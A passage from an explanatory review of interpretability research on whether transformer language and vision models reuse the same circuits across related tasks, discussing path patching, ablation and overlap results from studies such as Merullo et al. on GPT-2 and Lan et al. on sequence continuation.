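Sun also tested a task that depends more on knowledge than on procedure, judging whether statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" are true (this one is false because Cazorla is a soccer player). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered either directly after three examples or with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly raised circuit stability in both models, and accuracy also rose. Sun suggests that writing out smaller steps lets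 a model reuse the same components for each step.

However, the subtasks in this experiment were five random groups of examples. Random groups contain the same mix of problems, so comparing their circuits mostly measures how much the estimated circuit varies from sample to sample, as Sun partly concedes. In image transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that repeated circuit searches agree more when they use more examples.

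Chain-of-thought could have a similar effect, because a written explanation contains many more tokens than a one-word answer. Sun's measure sums an edge's effect over all output tokens, so longer outputs may give a steadier estimate even if the model reasons no better. A useful control would be to have the model write an equally long but irrelevant passage before it answers.

Other evidence also suggests that showing the steps helps. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that prompts with examples of both the component tasks and their combination can produce robust compositional generalisation. But chain-of-thought changes the prompt, the output and the accuracy at once, so we can't tell from Sun's experiment whether a more stable circuit produced the better answers.

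### Training that extends a task's range

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data, so they knew which problems were new to the models. They trained small transformers, with six layers of six attention heads, to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. Models trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. Other models also learned two parts of addition on numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. The best of these could often add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although the full additions in their training had stopped at 16.

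When the extra task was to copy the first number, the models were trained on longer inputs but did not learn to add longer numbers. The benefit of extra tasks also varied considerably with the random starting weights.

To test whether the tasks used the same parts of the model, Cai and colleagues ablated each of the 36 heads in turn and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. In most task groups, the two tasks came to depend on more similar sets of heads as the model got better at long problems during training. They found no such relationship for addition paired with copying.

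This is better evidence than Sun's for a link between reuse and generalisation, but the measure depends partly on the model's accuracy. A task on which the model scores 10 percent can lose at most 10 points when a head is ablated, while a task at 100 percent can lose far more. If the ablation tests included lengths that the model still failed on, the two tasks' losses would become more similar just because accuracy had improved. Cai and colleagues also compared the heads' attention patterns, which do not have this problem. On the arithmetic tasks, but not the string tasks, these patterns became more similar as generalisation improved.

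Even a reliable correlation might not reflect a cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on synthetic tasks that several different rules could solve perfectly. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones, but ablation showed that such patterns can suppress the rule they predict. A shared circuit could likewise predict generalisation without causing it.

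### Sharing the right things

Image classifiers provide a larger comparison between models. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained 48 classifiers on PACS, a collection of seven kinds of object shown as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each model on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. For every model, they found a circuit for each kind of object in each training style, and then calculated

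score = average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects

with the circuits in each comparison coming from different styles. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles. On two larger collections, it was 0.82 and 0.79.

Much of this correlation could come from the training method. Scores and accuracy were both low with ordinary training and both high with a method designed to find features that work in every style. But the correlation was also between 0.89 and 0.96 when Banerjee and colleagues compared different architectures trained with the same method. They prove that a model with perfect accuracy in every style must have the kind of circuits that get high scores. For imperfect models, they assume that higher accuracy goes with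 a higher score and support this only with experiments.

The score falls if a dog and a guitar use similar circuits, so a model can't score well by sharing everything. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) also treats high overlap between the circuits for different features as a sign that the model has mixed them up. In an image generator, an extra training objective improved performance on new combinations of features and reduced the number of attention heads that responded to several unrelated features. Sun's Boolean results are consistent with this, since using different circuits seemed to do no harm when parentheses could change the meaning.

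A missing shared circuit is not the only possible cause of errors. GPT-2 small sometimes closes the wrong number of parentheses, and *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes such errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. Of the 12 heads the paper lists as reliable in GPT-2 small, only one works for more than one number of closing parentheses.

### How much depends on the search

All these results depend on how the researchers find a circuit, and Li and Subramani showed that different methods can give different results for the same task. For example, in an image classifier, the method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) found circuits that kept 34 percent of the network and scored 95 percent, while a baseline method kept 70 percent and scored 83 percent. Sun used only one method, so it is unknown whether another would also find the five families of addition problems.

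Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with a task of recalling which object is in which box, then searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The result had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Yet the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit seems to combine two mechanisms. Its high faithfulness does not reveal this, and a better search alone would not solve the problem.

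The same could happen within Sun's subtasks. If Gemma handled sums with and without carrying differently, two groups of problems with similar proportions of each would still have similar average circuits, and the model would look stable despite using two procedures. Sun mentions dividing addition by carrying but reports results only for division by length. Since the formal definition uses the least stable division, any error from testing only one division overstates stability.

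Rai and colleagues also varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. The models were reasonably accurate on all the tasks used, so a model can apparently do fairly well on a task without having interchangeable circuits for all its versions. The proportion of shared edges did not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer, since the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for the former and 0.55 for the latter.

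## Two copying tasks in GPT-2: one circuit, mostly shared

Sun and Rai and colleagues compared versions of a single task, where some sharing is unsurprising. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether GPT-2 Medium also reuses components across tasks with different wording and grammar, which is less obvious. It compared the Mary task and the colour task. The model has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for at least one task, 25 mattered for both.

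### The two prompts

A typical prompt for the Mary task, or IOI, begins "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and continues with "Robert gave a ring to". The correct next word is "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium ranked the correct name above the other name in all 1,000 examples.

The colour task, called Colored Objects, is Merullo and colleagues' simplified version of a task from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. The prompt starts with a solved example in which a table holds an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and the answer to a question about the textbook is "Orange". It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by the question "What color is the pencil?" The correct answer is "Blue".

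The solved example makes GPT-2 Medium always answer with one of the three colours in the new list, but it picks the right one only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. GPT-2 Small did too poorly to be useful, so the researchers switched to the larger model, where they first had to find the Mary circuit again.

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task partly because it also involves copying one of several earlier words, and partly because they already knew it from previous work. Their result covers only two tasks that call for a similar strategy, so it can't show how common sharing is between tasks in general.

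### Path patching, step by step

At each position, an attention head compares a query with a key for every token so far, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. It then averages the tokens' values using these weights and writes the result into the residual stream. An earlier head can change which tokens a later head attends to, by changing the later head's queries or keys, or what it copies, by changing its values.

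Path patching isolates a head's effect along one such route. It uses two prompts that differ in one detail, such as prompt A, in which Robert gives the ring, and prompt B, in which Matthew does. The model should answer "Matthew" to A and "Robert" to B. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on A and save every activation.
2. Run it on B and save every activation.
3. Run B again, but give one head (the sender) its output from A. Hold the other heads at their saved B values, except the later heads under study (the receivers), which recompute their values in response to the sender.
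4. Run B once more with the receivers' new values in place, and measure how the logits of the two names change.

Merullo and colleagues first used the model's output as the receiver to find the heads that act on the answer directly. They then used those heads as receivers to find the heads that influence them, and continued backwards. They let the MLP blocks recompute in every run, so an effect that travels from one head to another through an MLP block still counts. But they tested only heads as senders, so neither circuit can include MLP blocks.

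### Stage by stage

In this literature, "15.14" means head 14 in layer 15, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Stage | Mary task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads (such as 6.4 and 9.3) | Detect that "Robert" has occurred before | Detect that "pencil" in the question has occurred before |
| Middle stage | Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) steer the mover heads away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7, 12.15) pass on which object the question asks about |
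| Mover heads (such as 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15) | Copy "Matthew" to the output | Copy "Blue" to the output |
| Negative mover head (19.1) | Lowers the score of "Robert" | Nearly inactive |

Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both respond to repetition. At the second "Robert", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "Robert", and an induction head attends to the token just after it. In both tasks, these heads supply the information that the middle stage uses.

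The inhibition heads and content gatherers use information about the repeated word in opposite ways. In the Mary task, the repeated word is a wrong answer, so the inhibition heads change the mover heads' queries to reduce their attention to it. In the colour task, the repeated word identifies the object being asked about, and the content gatherers attend from the last token of the prompt to "pencil" and "color" in the question. The mover heads use the resulting signal to find the pencil's colour.

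Mover heads do the copying in both tasks. Each raises the score of whatever word it attends to, so more attention to "Matthew" or "Blue" makes that answer more likely. Head 15.14 accounts for 28 percent of the logit difference in the colour task, and head 16.15 for 13 percent. Both are also important in the Mary task, although head 18.5 matters more there.

Head 19.1 instead lowers the score of the word it attends to. Wang and colleagues had found such heads in GPT-2 Small, where the heads attend to the names and lower the score of the correct answer, and suggested that this hedging protects the model from very confident mistakes. In GPT-2 Medium, 19.1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the score of the wrong name, which makes it the most important head for the Mary task. On the colour task, it puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, a common sign of an idle head,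 and accounts for only about 1 percent of the logit difference.

### What the 78 percent counts

To compare the circuits, Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2 percent of heads at each stage of patching. The Mary circuit has 29 heads and the colour circuit has 28, with 25 in both. Only the Mary circuit has the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only the colour circuit has the three content gatherers. The "78% overlap" is a Jaccard index, the 25 shared heads divided by the 32 heads that appear in at least one circuit.

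Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads from GPT-2 Medium's 384 would share 29 × 28/384, or about 2.1 heads, for an overlap index of about 0.04. This baseline is easy to beat, but even if both circuits had to come from the same 100 heads, chance would give only about 0.17. The paper's appendix on measuring overlap gives no chance value. It states that researchers have no settled criterion for which components belong to a circuit, and uses the share of heads in common as a reasonable estimate.

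The figure depends on the 2 percent threshold, which Merullo and colleagues chose as the smallest that included every head they had identified in both circuits. It also leaves out the model's 24 MLP blocks. If the two tasks used different MLP blocks, an index that covered all components would be lower.

GPT-2 Medium gets the colour task wrong half the time, which is also a problem for the comparison. Rai and colleagues consider circuit studies meaningful only for behaviour that a model shows reliably. Overlap also shows only which parts the two circuits share. Merullo and colleagues did not run the Mary circuit alone on the colour task, or remove it and measure the damage to the colour task and to an unrelated task.

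### Blocking the content gatherers

To check that the content gatherers carry the question to the mover heads, the researchers blocked their attention from the last token to the question. If these heads supply the whole signal, the model should still answer with a colour but be unable to pick the right one. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Applying the same block to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent, averaged over three draws.

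The test lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points, almost all of its 16-point advantage over guessing. Blocking attention to "pencil" alone brought accuracy down to about chance. Blocking attention to the word "color" did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because the solved example already shows that the answer should be a colour.

The result is good evidence that the colour task needs the content gatherers. But it does not share these heads with the Mary task, so the test supports the description of the colour circuit without adding evidence of reuse.

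### Repairing the colour circuit

The inhibition heads are active during the colour task, but they attend to the answer in the solved example and to all three colours in the new list, without attending more to the wrong colours. Their signal is therefore noise, and replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 percent.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the mover heads work the same way in both tasks, a correct inhibition signal should help the model on colours too. They overwrote the attention of the three inhibition heads and 19.1 at the last token of each prompt. For the question about the pencil, each head put half its attention on "black" and half on "yellow". They left the weights unchanged, so each head still processed those two words as training had taught it to. The results were:

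| Heads with overwritten attention | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new errors. It can't be used as a fix, though, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours the heads should attend to. Given that information, a large gain is not surprising in itself. The result for head 19.1 is the least informative, because this head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to and would probably do so even without a shared circuit.

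The inhibition heads provide a better test, because in the Mary task they act mainly by redirecting the mover heads. If the same connection works on colours, overwriting the inhibition heads' attention should make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. Merullo and colleagues checked this on the 496 examples that the model had already answered correctly, so the effect could not come from wrong answers becoming right. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percent on average, and their attention to the right colour stayed the same or rose, by 2.7 percent on average. Their direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled.

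The changes also appeared in the expected heads. Among the heads the researchers had not altered, those with the largest original effect on the answer tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

The repair is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78 percent overlap, because two circuits can overlap closely and still do different things, as the string circuits showed. The repair also tests a connection between components. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about the names task to correctly predict what the mover heads would do with colours in a prompt with a different structure.

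Merullo and colleagues did not report forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours, which would show whether the effect is special to the inhibition heads. They also did not force the inhibition heads to attend to the right colour, which should make the model worse. The experiment shows that the link between inhibition and mover heads can work on colours, although GPT-2 Medium gets no benefit from it there. The model does reuse the repetition and copying stages in the colour task.

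Merullo and colleagues suspect that timing keeps the model from using the link. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object the question concerns may not be ready in time for the inhibition heads to use it. Csordás and colleagues described the same constraint for a × b × c. GPT-2 Medium may have an inhibition mechanism that would solve the colour task if it came later in the network.

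Some of the model's errors have simpler causes. Head 19.15 copies "brown" far too readily, even when the word appears only in the solved example, and the model is also sensitive to the order of the three objects.

### Greater-than and capital cities

High overlap would mean little if every pair of tasks showed it, but Merullo and colleagues found essentially no overlap, in either the heads or what they do, between the Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small and the circuit described in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small favours two-digit endings above 32. Its last MLP blocks do this by raising the probability of later years.

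They then repeated the comparison in GPT-2 Medium and found a little more overlap. Its greater-than circuit has 18 components. Four of these (22 percent) are also in the colour circuit, and three (17 percent) are in the Mary circuit. They also studied a task with prompts such as "The capital of France is", where the model has to recall a fact from training. That circuit has 16 components, and four of them (25 percent) are in both the other circuits.

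These percentages understate the overlap in heads, because half of the components in the greater-than circuit and nine of the 16 in the capitals circuit are MLP blocks. These blocks could not count as shared with the Mary and colour circuits, which contain no MLP blocks because the method did not test them. The next table counts only heads. Its last column divides the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller circuit, as Csordás and colleagues did with IoMin.

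| Pair of tasks | Heads in each circuit | Shared | Shared by chance | Jaccard index | Share of the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and colours | 29 and 28 | 25 | 2.1 | 0.78 | 89% |
| Greater-than and colours | 9 and 28 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 44% |
| Greater-than and Mary | 9 and 29 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 33% |
| Capitals and colours | 7 and 28 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 57% |
| Capitals and Mary | 7 and 29 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 57% |

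The Mary and colour tasks still stand out for how much they overlap, but the other tasks also share more heads than chance predicts, in ways that make sense. Greater-than uses three of the same induction heads, because its prompt repeats "17". It also uses mover head 14.14, which Merullo and colleagues count as shared only with the colour task, although they list it elsewhere among the Mary task's movers. The capitals task uses four of the same mover heads to move the city's name to the output.

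GPT-2 Medium therefore seems to reuse individual stages in different combinations, and to share the whole sequence only when two tasks need nearly all the same steps. Alternatively, the overlap may simply reflect general-purpose components. Induction heads, for example, respond to almost any repetition, and Li and Subramani suspect that such components make up much of what unrelated tasks share.

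### Larger versions of GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues also looked at GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, but only at the heads that act directly on the answer. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important such heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

The two tasks shared kinds of head more consistently than they shared individual heads. All five shared heads in GPT-2 Large were mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten heads for the Mary task behaved as mover heads on both tasks, and one behaved as a negative mover head on both, even though none of these five ranked in the top ten for colours. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to produce the same result and is less likely to use the same head for both tasks.

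GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a task's top ten are a much smaller fraction of the model than the 2 percent threshold selected at each stage in GPT-2 Medium. If XL contains dozens of similar mover heads, two tasks could use largely the same group without sharing any of their top ten. Alternatively, XL could have learned separate movers for names and colours, much as Csordás and colleagues' networks learned a second adder. Telling these possibilities apart would require the full circuits, or a test of whether removing one task's movers harms performance on the other. Even without that evidence, the preliminary results make it risky to extend the 78 percent figure to larger models.

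### Changing the Mary sentence

Later studies tested whether the Mary circuit is stable within its own task. The circuit works by discarding the repeated name, so it should fail if both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests this in GPT-2 Small by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. A harder version mentions Mary three times.

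The full model did worse on these prompts but still usually chose the right name. On the version with two mentions of Mary, it preferred her about 89 percent of the time. Surprisingly, the original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain:

| Mentions of the correct name | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Logit difference, circuit with added connections |
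|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The cause is how researchers run a circuit by itself. The original circuit includes the route from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, since on ordinary prompts no other repetition matters. When researchers ablated everything else, they also cut the route from the second "Mary". The circuit could therefore detect only John's repetition, and it always steered the mover heads away from "John". The full model detected both repetitions, which made the task harder. Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject. As with the string circuits, the ablation gave the circuit information about the answer.

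They then searched for circuits for the new prompts by path patching and found the same 26 heads. The new circuits had the original 110 connections plus connections from the extra mentions of the correct name, 10 for prompts with two mentions and 20 for prompts with three. The overlap in connections is therefore 92 and 85 percent. These circuits recovered 77 and 78 percent of the full model's logit difference, so something outside them also affects the answer.

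The results support reuse of the heads but undermine the idea that the heads simply discard the repeated name. The model's choice between two repeated names seems to come partly from head 2.2, which favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when the first name is correct.

Rai and colleagues found less evidence of reuse when they tested more kinds of prompt. They compared circuits for sentences with two or three people, with or without an added sentence, in the active or passive voice ("John was given a drink by"), with the names in either order, and with "Person X" in place of names. Across three models, they tested 21 pairs. The circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs, in one direction for 14 and in neither for four. In GPT-2 Small, no pair transferred in both directions.

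These findings are compatible with complete reuse of heads. A circuit here is a set of connections, so if two versions of the task use the same heads but route information between them differently, one version's circuit may fail on the other. GPT-2 Small was also only 61 percent accurate on Rai and colleagues' prompts with three people, and 68 percent accurate on those with the added sentence. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads, so the Mary and colours tasks could also differ in their connections despite the overlap.

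### What the inhibition heads send

The repair showed that the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads in a new task, but not what information passes between them. In *Talking Heads*, the same three researchers, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), looked for this signal in the weights of GPT-2 Small.

Each head has one matrix that determines what it writes to the residual stream and another that determines what it compares when it decides where to attend. If W₁ is the writing matrix of an inhibition head and W₂ the comparing matrix of a mover head, a composition score measures how well they match:

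CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If one head wrote in a single direction and the other read from a single direction, the score would be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It would be 1 if they were parallel and 0 if they were perpendicular.

For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix with a singular value decomposition:

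W = s₁U₁V₁ᵀ + s₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each of the 64 terms in a GPT-2 Small head reads from one direction, writes to one direction and has a strength s. In each inhibition head, one or two terms matched mover head 9.9 far better than the rest. In head 8.6, the best term scored five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the best term from one inhibition head usually cut the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, although deleting head 7.3's best term had little effect.

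The researchers then replaced an inhibition head's output with points along its one important direction. Moving one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The signal therefore encodes a name's position rather than the name itself. Random heads and other terms did not have this effect. When they swapped the signals between two nearly identical prompts, the model's preference for the correct name shrank by 97.5 percent on average, and its answer switched in 35 percent of cases.

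A signal that means "avoid the first item" could serve many tasks. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that list several objects, then list all but one again in a different order, leaving the model to name the missing one. The inhibition heads attended strongly to the repeated objects without any intervention. In the colour task, the model did not use these heads without intervention, but that test was on a larger model.

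With more than two objects, moving the inhibition signal along one direction steered the mover head mainly to the first or the last. When the researchers varied the signals of three inhibition heads together, they could also steer it to objects in the middle. The region of signals that steered the head to each object shrank as the list grew, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects. By choosing a point in the right region, the researchers raised accuracy on three objects from 64 to 86 percent, and on eight objects to about 51 percent, roughly the unaltered model's score on four. As with the colours, they had to know the position of the right answer to choose the point.

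These experiments suggest that the reused inhibition heads provide a small, general pointer into a list. If the pointer has limited capacity, that could explain why the model becomes less reliable with longer lists. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which also traced signals by singular vectors, confirmed that such signals affect later heads in the Mary task, but found that later processing can noticeably change their effect on the model's performance.

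### The same mover head with different inputs

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reported subtle differences between the circuits for "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examined these differences more closely by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt.

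Their method starts from a head that attends to a particular token and finds which signals from earlier components caused that attention. It ranks the signals by their contribution, removes them one at a time until the attention drops below a threshold, and then repeats this for the heads that sent them. The researchers traced prompts with 15 different wordings and both name orders, and grouped the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared.

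In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and wording made little difference. The groups shared many signals, but mover head 9.9 received very different ones in each. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden" with Jack then giving something to Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the correct name comes first, this label doesn't apply, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues had a language model write these descriptions and regard them as suggestive. They also don't trace what causes an MLP block to send a signal, so part of each circuit is missing.

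This is roughly what a reusable function would look like. The mover head performs one operation, copying the word it attends to, and different upstream heads can supply the location. The content gatherers and inhibition heads of GPT-2 Medium fit this pattern because they guide largely the same movers by opposite means. The pattern also holds when Franco and colleagues translate the Mary task into other languages. However, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, find that a shared head's effect on later heads can also change with the task.

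Other models are organised differently. In Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording more than by name order. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with around a billion weights and found that the heads that perform the Mary task, and the type of attention pattern they use, differ between models.

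## The same operation on different material: sequences and languages

The Mary and colour tasks share a copying stage but need different steps before it. Other pairs of tasks share the whole operation and differ only in the material, such as continuing "3, 4, 5" and continuing "March, April, May", or making a verb agree with its subject in Spanish and in Italian. Shared subnetworks should be easiest to find in these pairs, so their absence would be strong evidence against reuse elsewhere.

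### Counting in digits, number words and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared GPT-2 Small's circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. Each prompt attaches consecutive numbers or months to unrelated names or objects. For example, one ends "Jeremy born in 4. Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in", and the correct next token is "6". The prompts for number words and months use the same surrounding text, and no sequence goes past 12 or December.

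To find a circuit, Lan and colleagues removed components one at a time, sweeping from the last layer to the first and back until they could remove no more. They removed each component by mean ablation, replacing its output with its average over prompts that contain a scrambled sequence, such as 8, 1, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3. Their score was the logit of the next member of the sequence minus the logit of the last member shown. They kept a component if removing it lowered the score below 80 percent of the full model's.

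The resulting circuits have 14 heads for digits, 19 for number words and 13 for months. Eight heads are in all three. Digits and number words share 13 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.65, while two random sets of those sizes would share about two. Months share eight heads with digits (0.42) and ten with number words (0.45). Each circuit shares only two to four heads with the Mary circuit, about as many as expected by chance.

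The table lists the five most important heads. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of the score lost when Lan and colleagues removed the head from the circuit running alone, and the second is the percentage lost when they removed it from the otherwise intact model.

| Head | Apparent role | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Responds to any repeated token | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
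| 1.5 | Links members of the same kind of sequence | 28 / 14 | 19 / 38 | – / 13 |
| 4.4 | Links neighbours in an ordered sequence | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | Brings the sequence to the last token | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest member and promotes the next | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |

The evidence for these roles is mainly attention patterns. When a prompt had its months in order but its numbers shuffled, head 1.5 linked numbers with numbers and months with months, while head 4.4 linked only the months. Head 0.1 had the same role here as in the Mary circuit, but the repeated phrase "born in" probably activates it in these prompts, so we can learn little about counting from it.

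Head 9.1 is a successor head, which turns an item into the next one. For numbers from 1 to 97, its five strongest outputs include the next number 87 percent of the time, compared with an average of 3 percent across all heads. But given "August", it promotes "eighth" and "ninth" instead of "September". The model still needs the head to handle months, perhaps because it supplies a position that a later component converts into a month.

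MLP 9, which runs straight after head 9.1, is a good candidate for that component. In 91 to 99.7 percent of prompts, depending on the sequence, the logit lens shows the last member just before MLP 9 and the next member just after it. Removing MLP 9 from the intact model lowers the score by 71 percent for digits and by 84 percent for each of the other sequences.

The digits column also shows how much backup routes can hide a head's role. Removing head 9.1 lowers the digit score by 35 percent when the circuit runs alone but by only 9 percent in the intact model. The model seems to have backup mechanisms for digits that it lacks for months.

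### Running one sequence's circuit on another

Lan and colleagues also tested cross-task faithfulness, which many overlap studies leave out. They ran each circuit alone on all three sequences and included the Mary circuit for contrast. The table gives each score as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
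| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| Mary task | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The Mary circuit is a useful control because it includes all 12 MLP blocks and 26 heads, more than any of the sequence circuits. It still fails, and its output slightly favors repeating the last member, as a copying circuit's would. The digit circuit's success on months therefore doesn't come from running a large part of the model.

The circuits transfer mostly in one direction. The digit circuit can continue a sequence of months, but the month circuit recovers less than half of the digit score, although the two are almost the same size. Rai and colleagues found the same asymmetry between versions of one task. The score also makes the test easier, because it measures only whether the circuit prefers June to May, not whether it prefers months to other words.

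GPT-2 Small doesn't use the same circuit for every ordered sequence. Lan and colleagues also tried the alphabet, decreasing sequences and the greater-than task, found more differences than similarities, and concentrated on the three sequences that matched. A decreasing sequence requires a different operation, but the alphabet requires the same one as counting, and GPT-2 Small still seems not to reuse its counting circuit for it. Lan and colleagues published no overlap figures for the alphabet.

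### From counting to arithmetic in Llama 2

In Llama-2-7B, a much larger model with 1,024 heads, the three circuits have roughly 80 to 90 heads each and share 16. Random sets of that size would share fewer than one head on average. Head 5.25 behaves like head 4.4 in GPT-2 Small, and head 20.17 is a successor head. Removing 20.17 from the circuits lowers the score by 57 percent on digits, 40 percent on number words and 27 percent on months.

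Lan and colleagues then deleted each whole set of heads and tested other mathematical prompts. The model failed on 92 to 100 percent of two-digit sums and subtractions, compared with 33 percent of sums and 20 percent of subtractions when they deleted 100 random heads. They took this as a sign that counting and arithmetic share circuits.

The result may reflect general damage instead. Lan and colleagues chose these heads because the model depends on them, and they did not test an unrelated task, such as the Mary sentence, after deleting them. The results for one-digit addition also look odd if the heads are shared machinery for numbers, because deleting the month heads ruined 92 percent of the sums, while deleting the digit heads ruined 62 percent and deleting the number-word heads ruined 46 percent.

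Deleting only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 is a more precise test. It ruined the model's answers to 37 percent of questions that ask which month comes a given number of months after another, while deleting three random heads ruined 13 percent. When asked for the month nine months after August, the model answered November instead of May.

Llama 2 could continue only a few Spanish sequences. Removing either head 16.0 or head 20.17 stopped it from continuing "uno dos tres", while removing a random head usually did not. Two number sequences and one month sequence are too few to show that counting in Spanish and English uses the same circuit, but they suggest that the same operation can apply across languages as well as formats.

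### The Mary task in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *The Same But Different*, using the Mary task, which works in much the same way in English and Chinese. They translated the sentences and names into Chinese, asked native speakers to check them, and ran both versions on BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. The model ranked the correct name above the incorrect one 100 percent of the time in English and 95 percent in Chinese.

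Zhang and colleagues first recorded how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream over 50 examples in each language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese tasks, and 0.48 between the English Mary task and an English task about verb tense. Much of the agreement between languages could therefore come from heads that are active in almost any text. They noticed this too, because many heads shared by the two English tasks were also active in Chinese.

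Path patching gave better evidence, because it finds the heads that affect the answer. The English and Chinese circuits used mostly the same heads, in the same roles, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether deleting the heads found in one language impaired performance in the other. The evidence for sharing is therefore the overlap between two circuits, each identified by interventions in its own language.

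### Two models with one design

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Small, trained on English text, and a version of CPM, trained on Chinese text. The models have the same architecture and number of weights. Both contain duplicate-token heads, inhibition heads and name movers, connected in largely the same way. The one small difference is that GPT-2 Small has negative name movers, while CPM has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name by reading directly from the duplicate-token heads.

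This result is an example of convergence, meaning that separate training runs arrived at similar solutions. It cannot be reuse, because the two models share no weights and neither could use the other's components.

The distinction also matters inside a single model. If training produces the same design separately for English and Chinese, a multilingual model could contain a copy for each language, much as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned two adders. The copies would have matching roles and attention patterns, so evidence of reuse has to show that the same heads perform the task in both languages and, ideally, that changing those heads changes the model's behavior in both. BLOOM meets the first condition.

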